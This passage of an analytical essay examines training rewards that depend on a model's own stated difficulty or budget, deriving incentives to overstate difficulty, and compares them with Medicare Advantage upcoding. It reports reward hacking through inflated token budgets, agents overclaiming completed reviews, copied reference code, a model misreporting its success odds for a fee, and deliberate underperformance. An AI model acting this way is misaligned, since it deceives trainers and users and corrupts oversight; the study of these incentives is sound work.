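where $m$ is that minimum. The best length $\ell^*$ is $(1-\alpha)B$ for a correct answer and $(1+\alpha)B$ for a wrong one. The rule thus favours correct answers that come in under budget and wrong answers that run over it, which is meant to encourage more thought where the model is failing. Even with the penalty, the worst correct answer earns 0.1, more than the best wrong one.

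Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the model writes a correct answer of 1,000 tokens. An accurate budget of 1,000 earns a reward of 0.75, while a budget of 2,000 earns the maximum of 1. Above 2,000, the answer falls outside the tolerance and the reward drops to 0.5, so the model does best by doubling its budget. The cap helps only when it is below 2,000. If it is 1,500, the best budget is exactly 1,500, which earns about 0.97. For a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, the incentive is to underestimate instead, because an accurate budget earns −0.25 and one of about 667 earns 0.

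Li and colleagues observed this kind of inflation in training. With a fixed and fairly loose tolerance, the model first learned to match its budget to the length of its answer. It later raised its budgets so that its answers fell near the bottom of the permitted range and earned more reward. Li and colleagues call this reward hacking, the usual term for behaviour that earns reward without achieving what the designer wanted. The result is direct evidence that a model can learn to inflate a declaration when the reward favours it, though the model was declaring effort rather than difficulty, and the excess reward came from a flaw in one formula.

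To counter this, they steadily tightened the tolerance during training, from 6 down to 0.1. By the formula, this limits how much the model gains from inflating its budget but doesn't remove the incentive. A correct answer with an accurate budget earns 0.75 at any tolerance, and once the tolerance is below 1, a budget somewhat above the true length always earns the most. At a tolerance of 0.1, however, the best budget is only 11 percent too large.

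Starting with a tight tolerance did not work either. With a fixed tolerance of 0.2, answers on AIME 2025 averaged 1,546 tokens and accuracy was 10.0 percent, compared with 4,288 tokens and 21.1 percent under the gradual schedule. Li and colleagues explain that a tight tolerance makes the budget shrink to the current answer length before the model has learned how much reasoning a problem needs.

Compared with the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, SelfBudgeter raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73.1 to 84.1 percent and cut average length from 2,865 to 1,232 tokens. But a version rewarded only for correctness and formatting did about as well, with 84.6 percent and 1,258 tokens. The reward's budget terms mattered more on hard problems. On AIME 2025, the version without them scored 20.0 percent using 11,095 tokens, while SelfBudgeter reached similar accuracy with well under half as many.

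Keeping to a budget doesn't show that the budget was necessary. The model controls both the budget and the length of its answer, so it can make a budget of 2,000 tokens accurate by writing 2,000 tokens. The cap is the only check on the budget that doesn't depend on what the model currently declares, and it is probably loose, since the original model's GSM8K answers were on average more than twice as long as SelfBudgeter's.

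### SWEAR: rating each part of an answer

*SWEAR* (Li, Lv and colleagues, October 2026) applies self-rating to questions about sound recordings. It comes from a different team than SelfBudgeter and trains a model to divide its answer into sections. Before the model plans its answer, describes the audio and reasons about it, it rates the difficulty of each of these sections from 1 to 5.

The ratings set a target length for each section, as a multiple of the length of a compressed reference answer. A rating of $k$ sets the target at $(k+27)/30$ of the reference length, which runs from 0.93 for a rating of 1 to 1.07 for a rating of 5. The reward falls by the square of the gap between the actual multiple and the target. High ratings also weaken the penalty for departing from the reference model, a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. At the highest ratings this penalty is half as strong,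 which leaves the model freer to change how it handles questions it rates as hard.

Whether the model gains by overstating or understating difficulty depends on the length of the section. At 1.5 times the reference length, a rating of 5 loses about 0.19 and a rating of 1 loses about 0.32, so overstating is better for the model. At half the reference length, the figures are reversed and understating is better. Close to the reference length, even the wrong extreme rating loses less than 0.02, which is small next to a reward for accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The looser penalty gives the model a reason to overstate only if the training method credits the rating for loosening it. SWEAR keeps this penalty outside the reward, so ordinary updates would not give that credit.

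A separate calibration term in the training loss pulls the ratings towards difficulty scores worked out in advance. Those scores come from other models' judgments of the recording and the question, such as how clear the question is, how complex the sound is and how much inference the answer needs. They don't measure the trained model's own chance of success, so a rating can match its target perfectly and still be a poor guide to that chance.

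When Li and colleagues removed rating calibration, accuracy fell from 73.5 to 70.3 percent on the MMAU benchmark and from 62.0 to 59.4 percent on MMAR. Average answer length fell slightly, from 197.1 to 188.5 tokens on MMAU and from 195.9 to 193.6 on MMAR. The experiment measured only accuracy and length, so it is unknown whether the ratings rose, fell or became noisier. The result suggests that calibrated ratings help the system work, but it is not evidence that the uncalibrated model misstated difficulty to gain reward.

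As with AdaCtrl, most of the reduction in answer length came before reinforcement learning. Answers on MMAU were 495 tokens long after training on the original long examples, 216 after training on compressed and rated examples, and 197 with the full method.

### Rewarding the prediction itself

A trainer can also pay for an accurate assessment directly, as Zeng and colleagues did. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Path of Self-Evolving Large Language Models*, had a model invent programming puzzles and then try to solve them. When it invents a puzzle, the model also predicts how many of its attempts will succeed. If $\hat p$ is the predicted share and $p$ is the actual share, the reward for the prediction is

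$$1-|p-\hat p|.$$

If a model predicts that it will succeed in five of eight attempts and then succeeds in three, it receives a reward of 0.75. Predicting a higher or lower share than it expects lowers the model's reward, as long as it knows what share to expect and doesn't change the outcome to fit its prediction.

The average score rose from 0.2 to over 0.6 within about 50 training steps, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as growing self-awareness. But always guessing one half would score at least 0.5, since that guess is never off by more than 0.5, so a score a little over 0.6 is only a modest improvement. The model can also raise its score by inventing puzzles whose results are easy to predict, such as trivial ones. It doesn't seem to have done this much, since the share of successful attempts started high and settled at around 0.6.

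The system also uses the prediction to grant something like an exemption. When every attempt at a puzzle fails, it may ask a larger model for a solution to learn from, and the chance of asking rises with the predicted difficulty and with how unfamiliar the puzzle appears. Zhang and colleagues left this off for the first 50 steps because the early predictions were too inaccurate. The system asked for help on 157 of 12,800 puzzles. The model can't get help just by predicting that a puzzle is hard, because its attempts must also fail, and overstating the difficulty lowers the model's reward.

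Accuracy depended on which puzzles received outside help. It averaged 28.0 percent on mathematics tests with no help, 28.4 percent when the system randomly shuffled the ranking it used to choose puzzles, and 32.3 percent with the real ranking. The ranking combines predicted difficulty with unfamiliarity, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model's self-assessment.

### Inferring difficulty instead of asking

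Three similar systems adapt length to difficulty without asking the model for a declaration. They use the pass rate instead.

*The Overthinker's DIET* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) defines a question's difficulty as one minus the model's pass rate. Its method, DIET, applies the full length penalty to questions the model always solves and no penalty to questions it always fails. It also sets longer target lengths for harder questions. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 48.6 to 50.2 percent, while average response length fell by 41 percent.

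Chen and colleagues also found a problem that affects any difficulty weight in GRPO. If the trainer adds a weighted length penalty to the outcome reward before dividing by the standard deviation, the division distorts the weight. The penalty becomes too weak on questions of medium difficulty, where results vary most, and too strong on questions where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. DIET avoids this by standardising the outcome reward and the penalty separately before combining them.

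*DeepCompress* (Liang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) compares a question's pass rate with a running average across questions, and gives shorter answers a higher reward when the pass rate is above that average and longer answers a higher reward when it is below. The same question can therefore count as hard at one stage of training and simple at another, depending on how well the model is doing on other questions. Only correct answers receive the length reward, because Liang and colleagues expected that giving it to all answers could lead the model to pursue length at the expense of accuracy.

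*CODA* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reduces the reward for longer correct answers on questions with pass rates above 75 percent and increases it on questions with pass rates below 25 percent. It makes no adjustment between those rates. The adjustment is always less than 20 percent, and wrong answers get no reward at any length. When Wu and colleagues tried rewarding length on wrong answers too, the model wrote longer answers without becoming more accurate. In the main experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, CODA used 16 percent fewer tokens than GRPO and had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared.

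Under these rules, a model cannot get a longer allowance by writing the word "hard", although pass rates can also be manipulated. The systems that do use declarations constrain them with outside measures. AdaCtrl uses pass rates, SelfBudgeter uses the original model's correct answers, and SWEAR uses scores from other models. A declaration adds little during training if the trainer already has pass rates. It is mainly useful afterwards, when someone asks a question once and the model has to decide how long to think.

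When nobody can repeat the work, the trainer has no pass rate for adjusting the reward or checking the difficulty the agent declares. Scores like SWEAR's would still be available, since another model can read the task without attempting it, but they may miss what the agent learned by doing the work.

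## Why a reward tied to stated difficulty favours misstatement

When a trainer uses a model's stated difficulty to set its benchmark, the model can earn more reward by working better or by stating a higher number. The argument that training will distort the statement has four premises:

- The statement changes the reward.
- The model can change the statement cheaply, without changing its work.
- Nobody checks the statement against the truth.
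- Training reinforces whatever earns more reward.

Under the reward $s-(1-r)$, where $s$ is the result and $r$ is the stated difficulty, rating the easy task's difficulty as 0.6 instead of 0.1 raises the average reward from 0 to 0.5 with no change in the work. Better work could add at most 0.1, since the model already succeeds 90 percent of the time.

Overstating difficulty also undoes the adjustment. If a model states a difficulty of 1 for every task, its benchmark is always 0 and its reward is the raw result, which averages 0.9 for the easy task and 0.4 for the hard one. This restores the half-point penalty for choosing hard work that the benchmark was supposed to remove.

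Whether the first premise holds depends on the reward rule. Some rules favour understatement instead, as AdaCtrl's length bonus did, and rules that take difficulty from pass rates don't use the model's stated difficulty.

### How the policy update raises the stated number

An ordinary baseline doesn't create this incentive, because it leaves the expected update unchanged. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the short proof, which uses the identity $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$. If the baseline $b$ depends only on the prompt $x$, its contribution to the expected update is

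$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The proof works because $b$ is the same for every response, so it can move outside the sum. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) points out that a baseline that depends on the response has to stay inside the sum, so the result may not be zero.

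A benchmark based on stated difficulty is a baseline of this second kind. Suppose each response $y$ consists of a stated difficulty $r$ followed by the work $z$. The benchmark is $1-r$, and its contribution becomes

$$\sum_y (1-r)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[1-r]=-\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r].$$

The update subtracts this contribution, so in full it is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(s-(1-r))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[s]+\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r].$$

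The first term raises the success rate. The second raises the average stated difficulty, which lowers the expected benchmark. The two terms have equal weight, so stating a difficulty 0.1 higher increases the expected reward as much as becoming 0.1 more likely to succeed.

The same term arises when researchers use response-dependent baselines to reduce noise. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that such a method must calculate or estimate this term, the gradient of the average baseline, and correct for it. Adding that correction here would cancel $\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]$ and leave only $\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[s]$, the update for a reward with no difficulty adjustment.

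Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an easy task and all of them succeed. In seven attempts it states a difficulty of 0.1 and earns 0.1, and in the eighth it states 0.6 and earns 0.6. The average reward is 0.1625, so the eighth attempt gets an advantage of about +0.44 and each of the others gets about −0.06. If the reward depended only on the result, all eight attempts would earn the same and the model would learn nothing from them. Because the reward depends on the stated difficulty, the model learns only to state a higher number.

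GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so in a group like this a small exaggeration gets the same advantage as a large one. The one attempt that differs from the rest gets a normalised advantage of about 2.65 whether its stated difficulty was 0.6 or 0.11.

Training reinforces the higher numbers even if they first appear at random, so the model doesn't need to intend to deceive. Something similar happened in *Kevin* (2025), which trained models to write fast code for graphics processors. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program it was supposed to replace. According to the paper, when a model can't write a correct program, these copies are probably the only attempts that earn any reward, so training reinforces them disproportionately.

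### How well the other premises hold

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) offers evidence that models cheat less when cheating takes more effort. The researchers hid a file containing the solution to a word game at six levels of difficulty, from easy to find to encrypted and buried among many folders, and ran each of five models 30 times at each level. On average, models cheated less as the file became harder to reach, and two of them cheated in every run at the easiest level and in none at the others. A model can misstate difficulty by writing 0.6 in place of 0.1, which takes less work than finding the file even at the easiest level.

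Training can also teach a model to relabel its work when relabelling is easy. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) describes an initial attempt to shorten a model's reasoning by penalising only the tokens inside the designated reasoning block. The model soon learned to close the block early and continue its long reasoning in the final answer.

A model loses more by misstating difficulty if the statement changes how it then works on the problem. When Huang and colleagues forced AdaCtrl to use the [Hard] tag on primary-school problems, answers grew from 349 to 2,058 tokens, and accuracy rose from 91.0 to 92.6 percent. On the mixed MATH500 set, length nearly doubled and accuracy fell from 74.0 to 71.2 percent. A model trained this way can't call every problem hard without using more tokens and sometimes losing accuracy. By contrast, a difficulty estimate used only to set a benchmark need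 not affect the work at all.

The third premise, that nobody checks the statement, is close to true for a single task. A model still succeeds four times in ten on tasks with a difficulty of 0.6, so one success doesn't contradict the claim that the task was hard. A trainer who believes the claim would see the success as unusually good work.

Agents often misreport their work even when a record could expose them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, then compared each agent's final report with the transcript of its actions, which required no judgement about intent. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Agents missed at least one file in 67.9 percent of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent of these incomplete runs, the report either claimed a full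 review or didn't disclose the gap. These reports concern completed work rather than difficulty, and the study didn't test what caused the misreporting. Difficulty is also harder to check, because a transcript records which files an agent opened but not how likely it was to succeed.

The fourth premise needs a qualification, because training can reinforce a behaviour only if the model sometimes produces it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave an AI judge a deliberate bias towards particular wording, formatting, tone or self-praise, and used that judge to train models on two data sets. The models learned to exploit the wording and self-praise biases on both. They showed no exploitation in two of the eight combinations of bias and data set, and the paper suggests the rewarded behaviour may have been too rare in those domains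 for training to find it. Where models did exploit a bias, the time they took to do so varied considerably.

The same limit applies to stated difficulty. If a model states 0.6 with probability $q$ and 0.1 otherwise, the push towards 0.6 is proportional to $q(1-q)$. When the model states 0.6 once in a hundred times, the push is about 4 percent as strong as when it states each number half the time. An overconfident model may start with a push about this weak, because it would rarely state a difficulty as high as 0.6 at first. But training can also raise the stated difficulty gradually. If the model usually states 0.01 and sometimes states 0.02, training can reinforce the higher number and repeat the process from there.

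No published training run appears to have measured whether stated difficulty inflates when overstating it raises the reward. In the closest result, SelfBudgeter's model learned to inflate its declared token budget. AdaCtrl's tags could have drifted during training, because Huang and colleagues removed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. But they report the share of each tag only after training, and their reward favoured understatement. The prediction of inflation therefore rests on the derivation and on evidence that models learned other behaviours because those behaviours were rewarded.

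### Using the statement only as a baseline

One reply is that the trainer can treat the statement and the work separately. The tokens that state the difficulty earn reward only for accuracy, and the trainer uses the statement as a baseline only for the tokens that come after it. By then the stated number is part of the context, so it is the same for every way the work might continue:

$$\sum_z \pi_\theta(z\mid x,r)\,(1-r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x,r)=(1-r)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

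The term that rewarded a higher stated difficulty is gone. *Off-OAB* (2024) uses a related result for actions with several components: when the policy chooses the components independently, the baseline for one may depend on the others without biasing the update. In text, each token depends on the ones before it, so the baseline for a token should use only what the model wrote earlier.

An accurate statement still helps because it reduces noise, though misstatement no longer changes the average direction of learning. In the two-task example, the average squared advantage, a rough measure of that noise, is about 0.23 with the common benchmark of 0.65 and 0.165 with accurate benchmarks. If the model states 0.6 for the easy task, the figure rises to 0.29.

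This method requires the model to state the difficulty before it does the work. A later rating can't serve as a baseline because the work may have influenced it. The agent in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* gives its confidence along with each action, so a trainer could safely use that number for later actions but not for the current one. The agent predicts the final outcome because a long task often has several acceptable next steps, which makes it unclear whether any single step is correct.

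The trainer must also avoid applying the reward for accurate predictions to the tokens in which the model does the task. Otherwise, a model that has called a task very hard can make its prediction more accurate by failing. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) further separates prediction from task work by training a companion model to estimate confidence, leaving the policy's answers unchanged. This removes the conflict of interest, but the estimate no longer comes from the model that earns the reward.

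The drawback of the remedy is that the statement no longer changes what the trainer rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a baseline as "not a reward-shaping term". Suppose the agent chooses one of the two tasks, states its difficulty and then does the work. The tokens that make the choice come before the statement, so they receive the raw result, which averages 0.9 for the easy task and 0.4 for the hard one. Training still pushes the agent towards the easy task. To remove that push, the benchmark has to differ between the tasks and affect the tokens that choose between them, which makes it part of the reward again.

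A trainer could try to protect the statements by asking for them earlier. The agent would rate both tasks, choose one and then attempt it. The choice would earn the result minus the stated benchmark for the chosen task, while the ratings would earn reward only for accuracy. This removes the direct reward for exaggerating. But if $d$ is the true difficulty, the choice earns an average of

$$(1-d)-(1-r)=r-d,$$

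which is exactly the amount by which the rating exceeds the truth. Training would therefore favour tasks that the model overrates, even if it overrates them by honest mistake. The ratings of tasks that the agent doesn't choose would also go unchecked, because it never attempts them.

### Overstatement, reduced effort and choice of task

A model can also make a false claim of difficulty look true by working less. The table compares this with plain overstatement on the easy task, with the reward $s-(1-r)$ again applied to the whole response.

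| Behaviour | Stated difficulty | Success rate | Average reward | Do the results fit the statement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest statement, full effort | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | Yes |
| Overstatement, full effort | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.5 | No |
| Overstatement, reduced effort | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | Yes |

Reducing effort cancels the gain from overstating difficulty, so a model has no reason to do it under this reward alone. That changes if the trainer also penalises statements that don't match the results. With a large enough penalty, overstating difficulty and then working hard is the worst option, while honest work and deliberate underperformance both average 0. If the reward also penalises length or time, underperformance scores higher because it uses less of both. A check that only compares statements with results may therefore lead the model to do worse work rather than report difficulty accurately.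 Its statement is still wrong, since difficulty assumes full effort, but the check no longer detects the error.

When difficulty is measured by pass rates, overstating it has no effect, but a model can still raise it by failing on purpose. Chen and colleagues designed DIET to penalise length less on questions the model often fails. In DIET, one deliberate failure in a group of eight attempts raises the question's measured difficulty by 0.125. The failed attempt loses its reward for success, while the lighter length penalty benefits the whole group, so an attempt gains little by failing deliberately.

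*DARE* (2026) gives wrong answers a bonus when a prompt's estimated difficulty is above a threshold. The bonus grows with the answer's length relative to the longest attempt in the group, and is meant to encourage exploration when every attempt fails. A correct answer still earns more, provided the bonus is smaller than the reward for success. But among wrong answers, a repetitive one gets the same bonus as an equally long one that explores new approaches.

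An agent has more reason to underperform if the trainer measures difficulty once and uses the result for a long time. Suppose one attempt at an easy task sets the benchmark for the next hundred tasks. An agent that fails the first attempt on purpose loses the reward for one success but lowers the benchmark on every later task. Ordinary training wouldn't reinforce this strategy if it credited each attempt only with its own reward, but it could if the first attempt and the later tasks belonged to the same episode. A model that understood the arrangement might also work out the strategy by reasoning.

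A model can raise its reward by choosing certain tasks, without lying or reducing its effort. Suppose two tasks both have a true difficulty of 0.4, but the model honestly rates one at 0.3 and the other at 0.6. The first earns an average reward of −0.1 and the second +0.2. A model trained to choose between them learns to pick the second, whose difficulty it overestimates. A long routine calculation might be such a task, if the model mistakes the amount of work for a low chance of success.

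Open-ended assignments allow this sort of choice within a single task. In *Kevin*, a stronger, 32-billion-parameter model was supposed to speed up programs by combining several operations into one. It combined only the simple operations and left the convolutions, the part most worth improving, unchanged. The developers then gave zero reward to any answer that still used the original library's operations. The model's reward didn't depend on a difficulty rating, but if it had, the model could have earned still more by describing the simple part as hard.

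### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a language model will misstate its self-assessment for payment, though it used prompts rather than training. It models a user who decides, in each of two rounds, whether to do a task herself or hire an AI agent. The agent privately learns its probability of success, which in the experiment is 0.85 on an easy task and 0.15 on a hard one, and then reports one of the two numbers. The user pays a fee whenever she hires the agent, whether or not it succeeds. The agent can therefore profit by claiming that a hard task is easy, whereas a bonus for difficulty would encourage it to claim that an easy task is hard.

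In the experiment, a finished task is worth 1 to her, doing it herself costs 0.5, and the agent's fee is 0.1. On average, hiring the agent leaves her 0.25 better off than doing the work herself if the task is easy, and 0.45 worse off if it is hard. She should therefore hire it only for easy tasks, but she doesn't know which tasks are easy or whether the agent is honest. She learns whether it succeeded only if she hires it.

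Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium of this game, meaning that a self-interested agent would gain by departing from it. If the user believes that every agent reports honestly, she will blame bad luck when an agent claims a high chance of success and then fails, because an honest agent also fails 15 percent of the time on easy tasks. The agent can therefore exaggerate on a hard task, collect the fee and keep her trust. This matters for the third premise because the results the user does see don't deter lying as long as she believes the reports.

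Reputation can limit exaggeration without eliminating it. An agent whose reputation would survive a failure always exaggerates. An agent that could lose its next fee after one failure exaggerates only some of the time, unless it values the present fee enough. It hides easy tasks only when the user thinks fewer than half of all agents are honest.

The researchers then put gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, in the agent's position. In the prompt, they gave the model its true probability of success, so a false report could not be a mistake about its own ability. They also described the model as "strategic", explained that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, and told it to maximise its payoff. Across 3,999 valid responses, with varying reputations and weights on the present fee, the model claimed a high chance of success on 56 percent of hard tasks and, truthfully,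 on 98 percent of easy ones.

The instructions all but invited the model to misreport, so the 56 percent rate is weak evidence of how often models do so unprompted. The incentive does seem to have mattered, because false claims rose by about 15 percentage points as the weight on the present fee went from 0.05 to 0.65. The rate also varied with the prompt's wording, from 56 to 86 percent across five versions, and the headline figure of 56 percent is the lowest of the five.

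A second experiment used real mathematics questions and left the model to estimate its own chances of being right. When asked plainly, the model was right 72.6 percent of the time and stated an average confidence of 82.2 percent. In the game, its confidence rose to 85.8 percent and its accuracy fell to 66.5 percent, so its overconfidence doubled. Most of that increase came from the drop in accuracy, which Arghal and colleagues could not explain. The reports also became less informative. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers shrank from 28.5 to 13.9 points, and the model stated complete certainty in more than half of its reports in the game.

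To estimate the harm, Arghal and colleagues combined the reporting rates from the first experiment with their model of the user. A user who believes the reports loses 68 percent of what she would have gained by delegating to an honest agent. About 71 percent of that loss remains even if she knows exactly how the agent exaggerates and chooses her best response. She can discount the reports, but she can't tell which tasks were hard when the agent gives the same report for many easy and hard tasks.

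## Upcoding in health care as a precedent

In health care, some rewards have depended on reported severity for decades. Governments ask doctors, hospitals and insurers how sick their patients are, then use the answers to set payments or correct performance scores.

### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

In traditional Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, the government pays doctors and hospitals mainly for the services they provide. In Medicare Advantage, it instead pays insurers a set amount for each enrollee, multiplied by that person's risk score. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs both programmes, uses traditional Medicare's records to estimate how much each medical condition adds to annual spending. To calculate a person's risk score, CMS adds the amounts for the conditions the insurer reports to an amount for characteristics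 such as age and sex, then divides the total by average spending.

Johnson (2026), in *Accuracy of Medicare Advantage risk adjustment at the plan level*, gives the example of a 74-year-old woman. Her demographic characteristics count for \$4,170, diabetes with chronic complications for \$1,753 and vascular disease with complications for \$4,804. Dividing the total of \$10,727 by the average of \$10,558 gives her a risk score of 1.016. Without the vascular diagnosis, her score would be 0.561, so that diagnosis raises the payment for her by about 80 percent.

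The risk score has the same role as the benchmark in an AI agent's reward. An insurer gains when an enrollee costs less than the payment, and it can increase this gain either by treating her more efficiently or by reporting another condition. Most doctors in traditional Medicare have little reason to report every condition, because they are paid according to the procedures they carry out.

### Fuller recording and false reporting

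"Upcoding" has several meanings. *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding* (Dowd, 2025) cites a definition from the research organisation RAND, which covers any coding of a patient as more complex than they would have been coded if payment didn't depend on complexity. Another definition covers only codes for more severe conditions or costlier procedures than the provider diagnosed or performed. A doctor who records a true diagnosis only because it pays is upcoding under the first definition but not the second.

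Even true diagnoses can lead to overpayment, because CMS sets its prices using traditional Medicare's less complete records. Suppose 20 people in every 100 have a disease that adds \$9,000 to a basic annual cost of \$10,000, and doctors in traditional Medicare record it for only 10 of them. Average spending is \$19,000 among those 10 and \$11,000 among the other 90, who include the unrecorded cases. CMS would therefore pay \$11,000 for everyone and another \$8,000 for each recorded case. An insurer that enrols an identical group of 100 people and correctly records all 20 cases receives \$1.26 million, nearly 7 percent more than the \$1.18 million the group would cost in traditional Medicare.

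Insurers also search for diagnoses. In a health risk assessment, a clinician asks about a patient's conditions at an annual check-up or on a home visit. In a chart review, the insurer's staff or software look through medical records for conditions that doctors did not report. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, reports in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that 5.7 million condition entries from 2022 appeared only in health risk assessments and 9.0 million only in chart reviews. No other record from that year showed a doctor or hospital treating these conditions. MedPAC estimates that the two tools together brought insurers about \$34 billion in 2023 and accounted for about half of the extra coding.

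A chart review can find real illnesses and still be one-sided. Several lawsuits allege that insurers used these reviews to find new diagnosis codes but not to check the ones they had already submitted.

Some codes lack adequate support in the patient's medical record, which breaks Medicare's rules. Audits of 2007 data found overpayments well above 10 percent for most of the insurance contracts examined. However, MedPAC points out that unsupported codes and extra coding overlap only partly, by an unknown amount. Unsupported codes may be just as common in traditional Medicare, in which case they don't widen the gap between the programmes. The gap may also widen because of well-supported codes that doctors in traditional Medicare would not have recorded.

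Evidence from outside the diagnosis codes suggests that much of the extra coding does not reflect sicker patients. One study that MedPAC cites found from laboratory data and medical records that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare. Another study found that, in the data that determine payment, obesity appeared 96 percent more often in Medicare Advantage and moderate (stage 3) chronic kidney disease 56 percent more often. A third followed patients whose doctors joined corporate primary care practices. The patients' risk scores rose by 25 percent within two years, with no matching rise in their use of care or in risk scores calculated from their prescriptions.

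*Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* ranked insurers' contracts by how intensively they coded patients who had switched from traditional Medicare. Patients in the contracts with the most intensive coding received fewer of the procedures and prescriptions that normally go with their diagnoses. This is consistent with exaggerated coding, but it could also happen if an insurer restricted care for real illnesses.

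### The payment gap in 2026

MedPAC projects that the government will pay Medicare Advantage insurers \$615 billion in 2026, \$76 billion more than the same people would cost in traditional Medicare. Most of this gap comes from favourable selection, meaning that the people who join tend to cost less than their risk scores predict.

| | Effect relative to spending in traditional Medicare | Amount |
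|---|---|---|
| Before coding and selection | −1% | −\$3 billion |
| Extra coding | +4% | +\$22 billion |
| Favourable selection | +11% | +\$57 billion |
| Total | +14% | +\$76 billion |

The coding figure already accounts for a correction. MedPAC projects that extra coding raises risk scores by about 10 percent, and the law requires CMS to cut all Medicare Advantage scores by at least 5.9 percent to offset this.

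An insurer can gain from both selection and coding on the same person. For example, a person might cost \$9,100 in traditional Medicare but have a risk score there that predicts \$10,000. If CMS paid the predicted amount, the insurer would gain \$900 from selection without adding any codes. If the insurer then raised her score by 10 percent and CMS applied its cut, the payment would be about \$10,350, and the extra \$350 would be due to coding.

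MedPAC estimates selection by looking at people who switched from traditional Medicare to a private plan. It compares their spending before the switch with what their risk scores predicted then, before private insurers had coded anything for them. In 2023 the estimated ratio of actual to predicted spending was 91 percent, close to its level in every year since 2015.

It estimates coding by comparing risk scores in the two programmes among people of the same age, sex, institutional status and eligibility for Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes). It assumes that these groups are equally ill on average and attributes the remaining difference to coding. This method underestimates coding if Medicare Advantage enrollees are actually healthier than their counterparts, and overestimates it if they are sicker. Adding further characteristics to the comparison had little effect on the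 result.

Insurers differ widely in how heavily they code. In 2024, about half of them, covering 16 percent of enrollees, coded so little that the across-the-board cut left them worse off. Eight insurers had scores more than 20 percent above the level in traditional Medicare. Among the ten largest, scores ranged from about 8 percent below that level to about 20 percent above it. A uniform correction therefore penalises insurers that report modestly and leaves the heaviest coders with much of their gain.

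CMS also revised the formula. The new version, V28, removes or limits payment for diagnoses that private insurers recorded much more often, and CMS phased it in between 2024 and 2026. MedPAC calculates that in 2024 extra coding would have raised scores by about 9 percent under V28 alone, compared with 18 percent under the old formula. The heaviest coders generally lost the most, but the change affected some insurers with similar coding levels very differently. Three insurers with levels between 14.5 and 14.9 percent under the old formula had levels of 0.5, 8.6 and 11.8 percent under V28. *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers* (Marr, Ryan and Meyers, 2026) applied both formulas to 2021 data and also found large differences between insurers, with average scores 5.8 percent lower under V28.

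It is too early to know whether the improvement will last. The 2026 figure is a projection, and MedPAC notes that it doesn't explicitly allow for insurers adapting to V28. An earlier revision, phased in from 2014 to 2016, also reduced extra coding, but KFF reports that the effect of coding on payments, after subtracting the legal cut, then grew from 2 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in 2023. Correa and Patil, in *The Game(ing) isn't Over*, note that companies are already selling training and AI tools for coding under V28. Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026), in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, discuss another paper's forecast that the recent reforms will significantly reduce the problem, and call for research on how insurers respond.

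### The insurers' objections

Insurers dispute these estimates. Their trade association, AHIP, argues in *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025) that CMS in effect rejected MedPAC's estimate at the time, which put the uncorrected effect of coding at 10 percent. CMS may cut risk scores by more than the legal minimum, but after its own analysis it kept the 2026 cut at 5.9 percent and called that sufficient.

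Later work by CMS staff weakens that argument. *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (Health Affairs Forefront, 2026) explains that both CMS and the commission put the uncorrected effect at 10 percent in 2022, under the old formula. CMS staff estimated that it would have been 1.5 to 2.0 percent that year if V28 had been fully in force. The commission's 4 percent for 2026 includes growth in coding after 2022, so the two estimates are broadly compatible. Still, the insurers were right that the 10 percent figure was too high for V28. Once it had newer data, the commission also lowered its estimate of extra coding in 2025, before the legal cut, from 16.4 to 12.5 percent.

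Another objection concerns the people in the comparison. In an AHIP-supported study, the data company Inovalon followed 10,287 people who joined a private plan within three months of turning 65, and matched them with similar people in traditional Medicare. It concluded that private plans attract costlier people and reduce Medicare's spending. Health Affairs Forefront replies that such a sample can't represent 35.5 million enrollees, many of whom joined later or are disabled. It adds that another Inovalon study found even more favourable selection among new enrollees than the commission did. Paul Ginsburg, who co-wrote the reply, is a former vice chair of the commission and so isn't neutral, but the sample's limits are clear from its design.

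Insurers also say the estimates leave out the value of the extra benefits their plans provide, such as dental care. Those benefits may be a good reason to spend the money, but they don't change how much more the government pays.

### Studies of how coding responds to incentives

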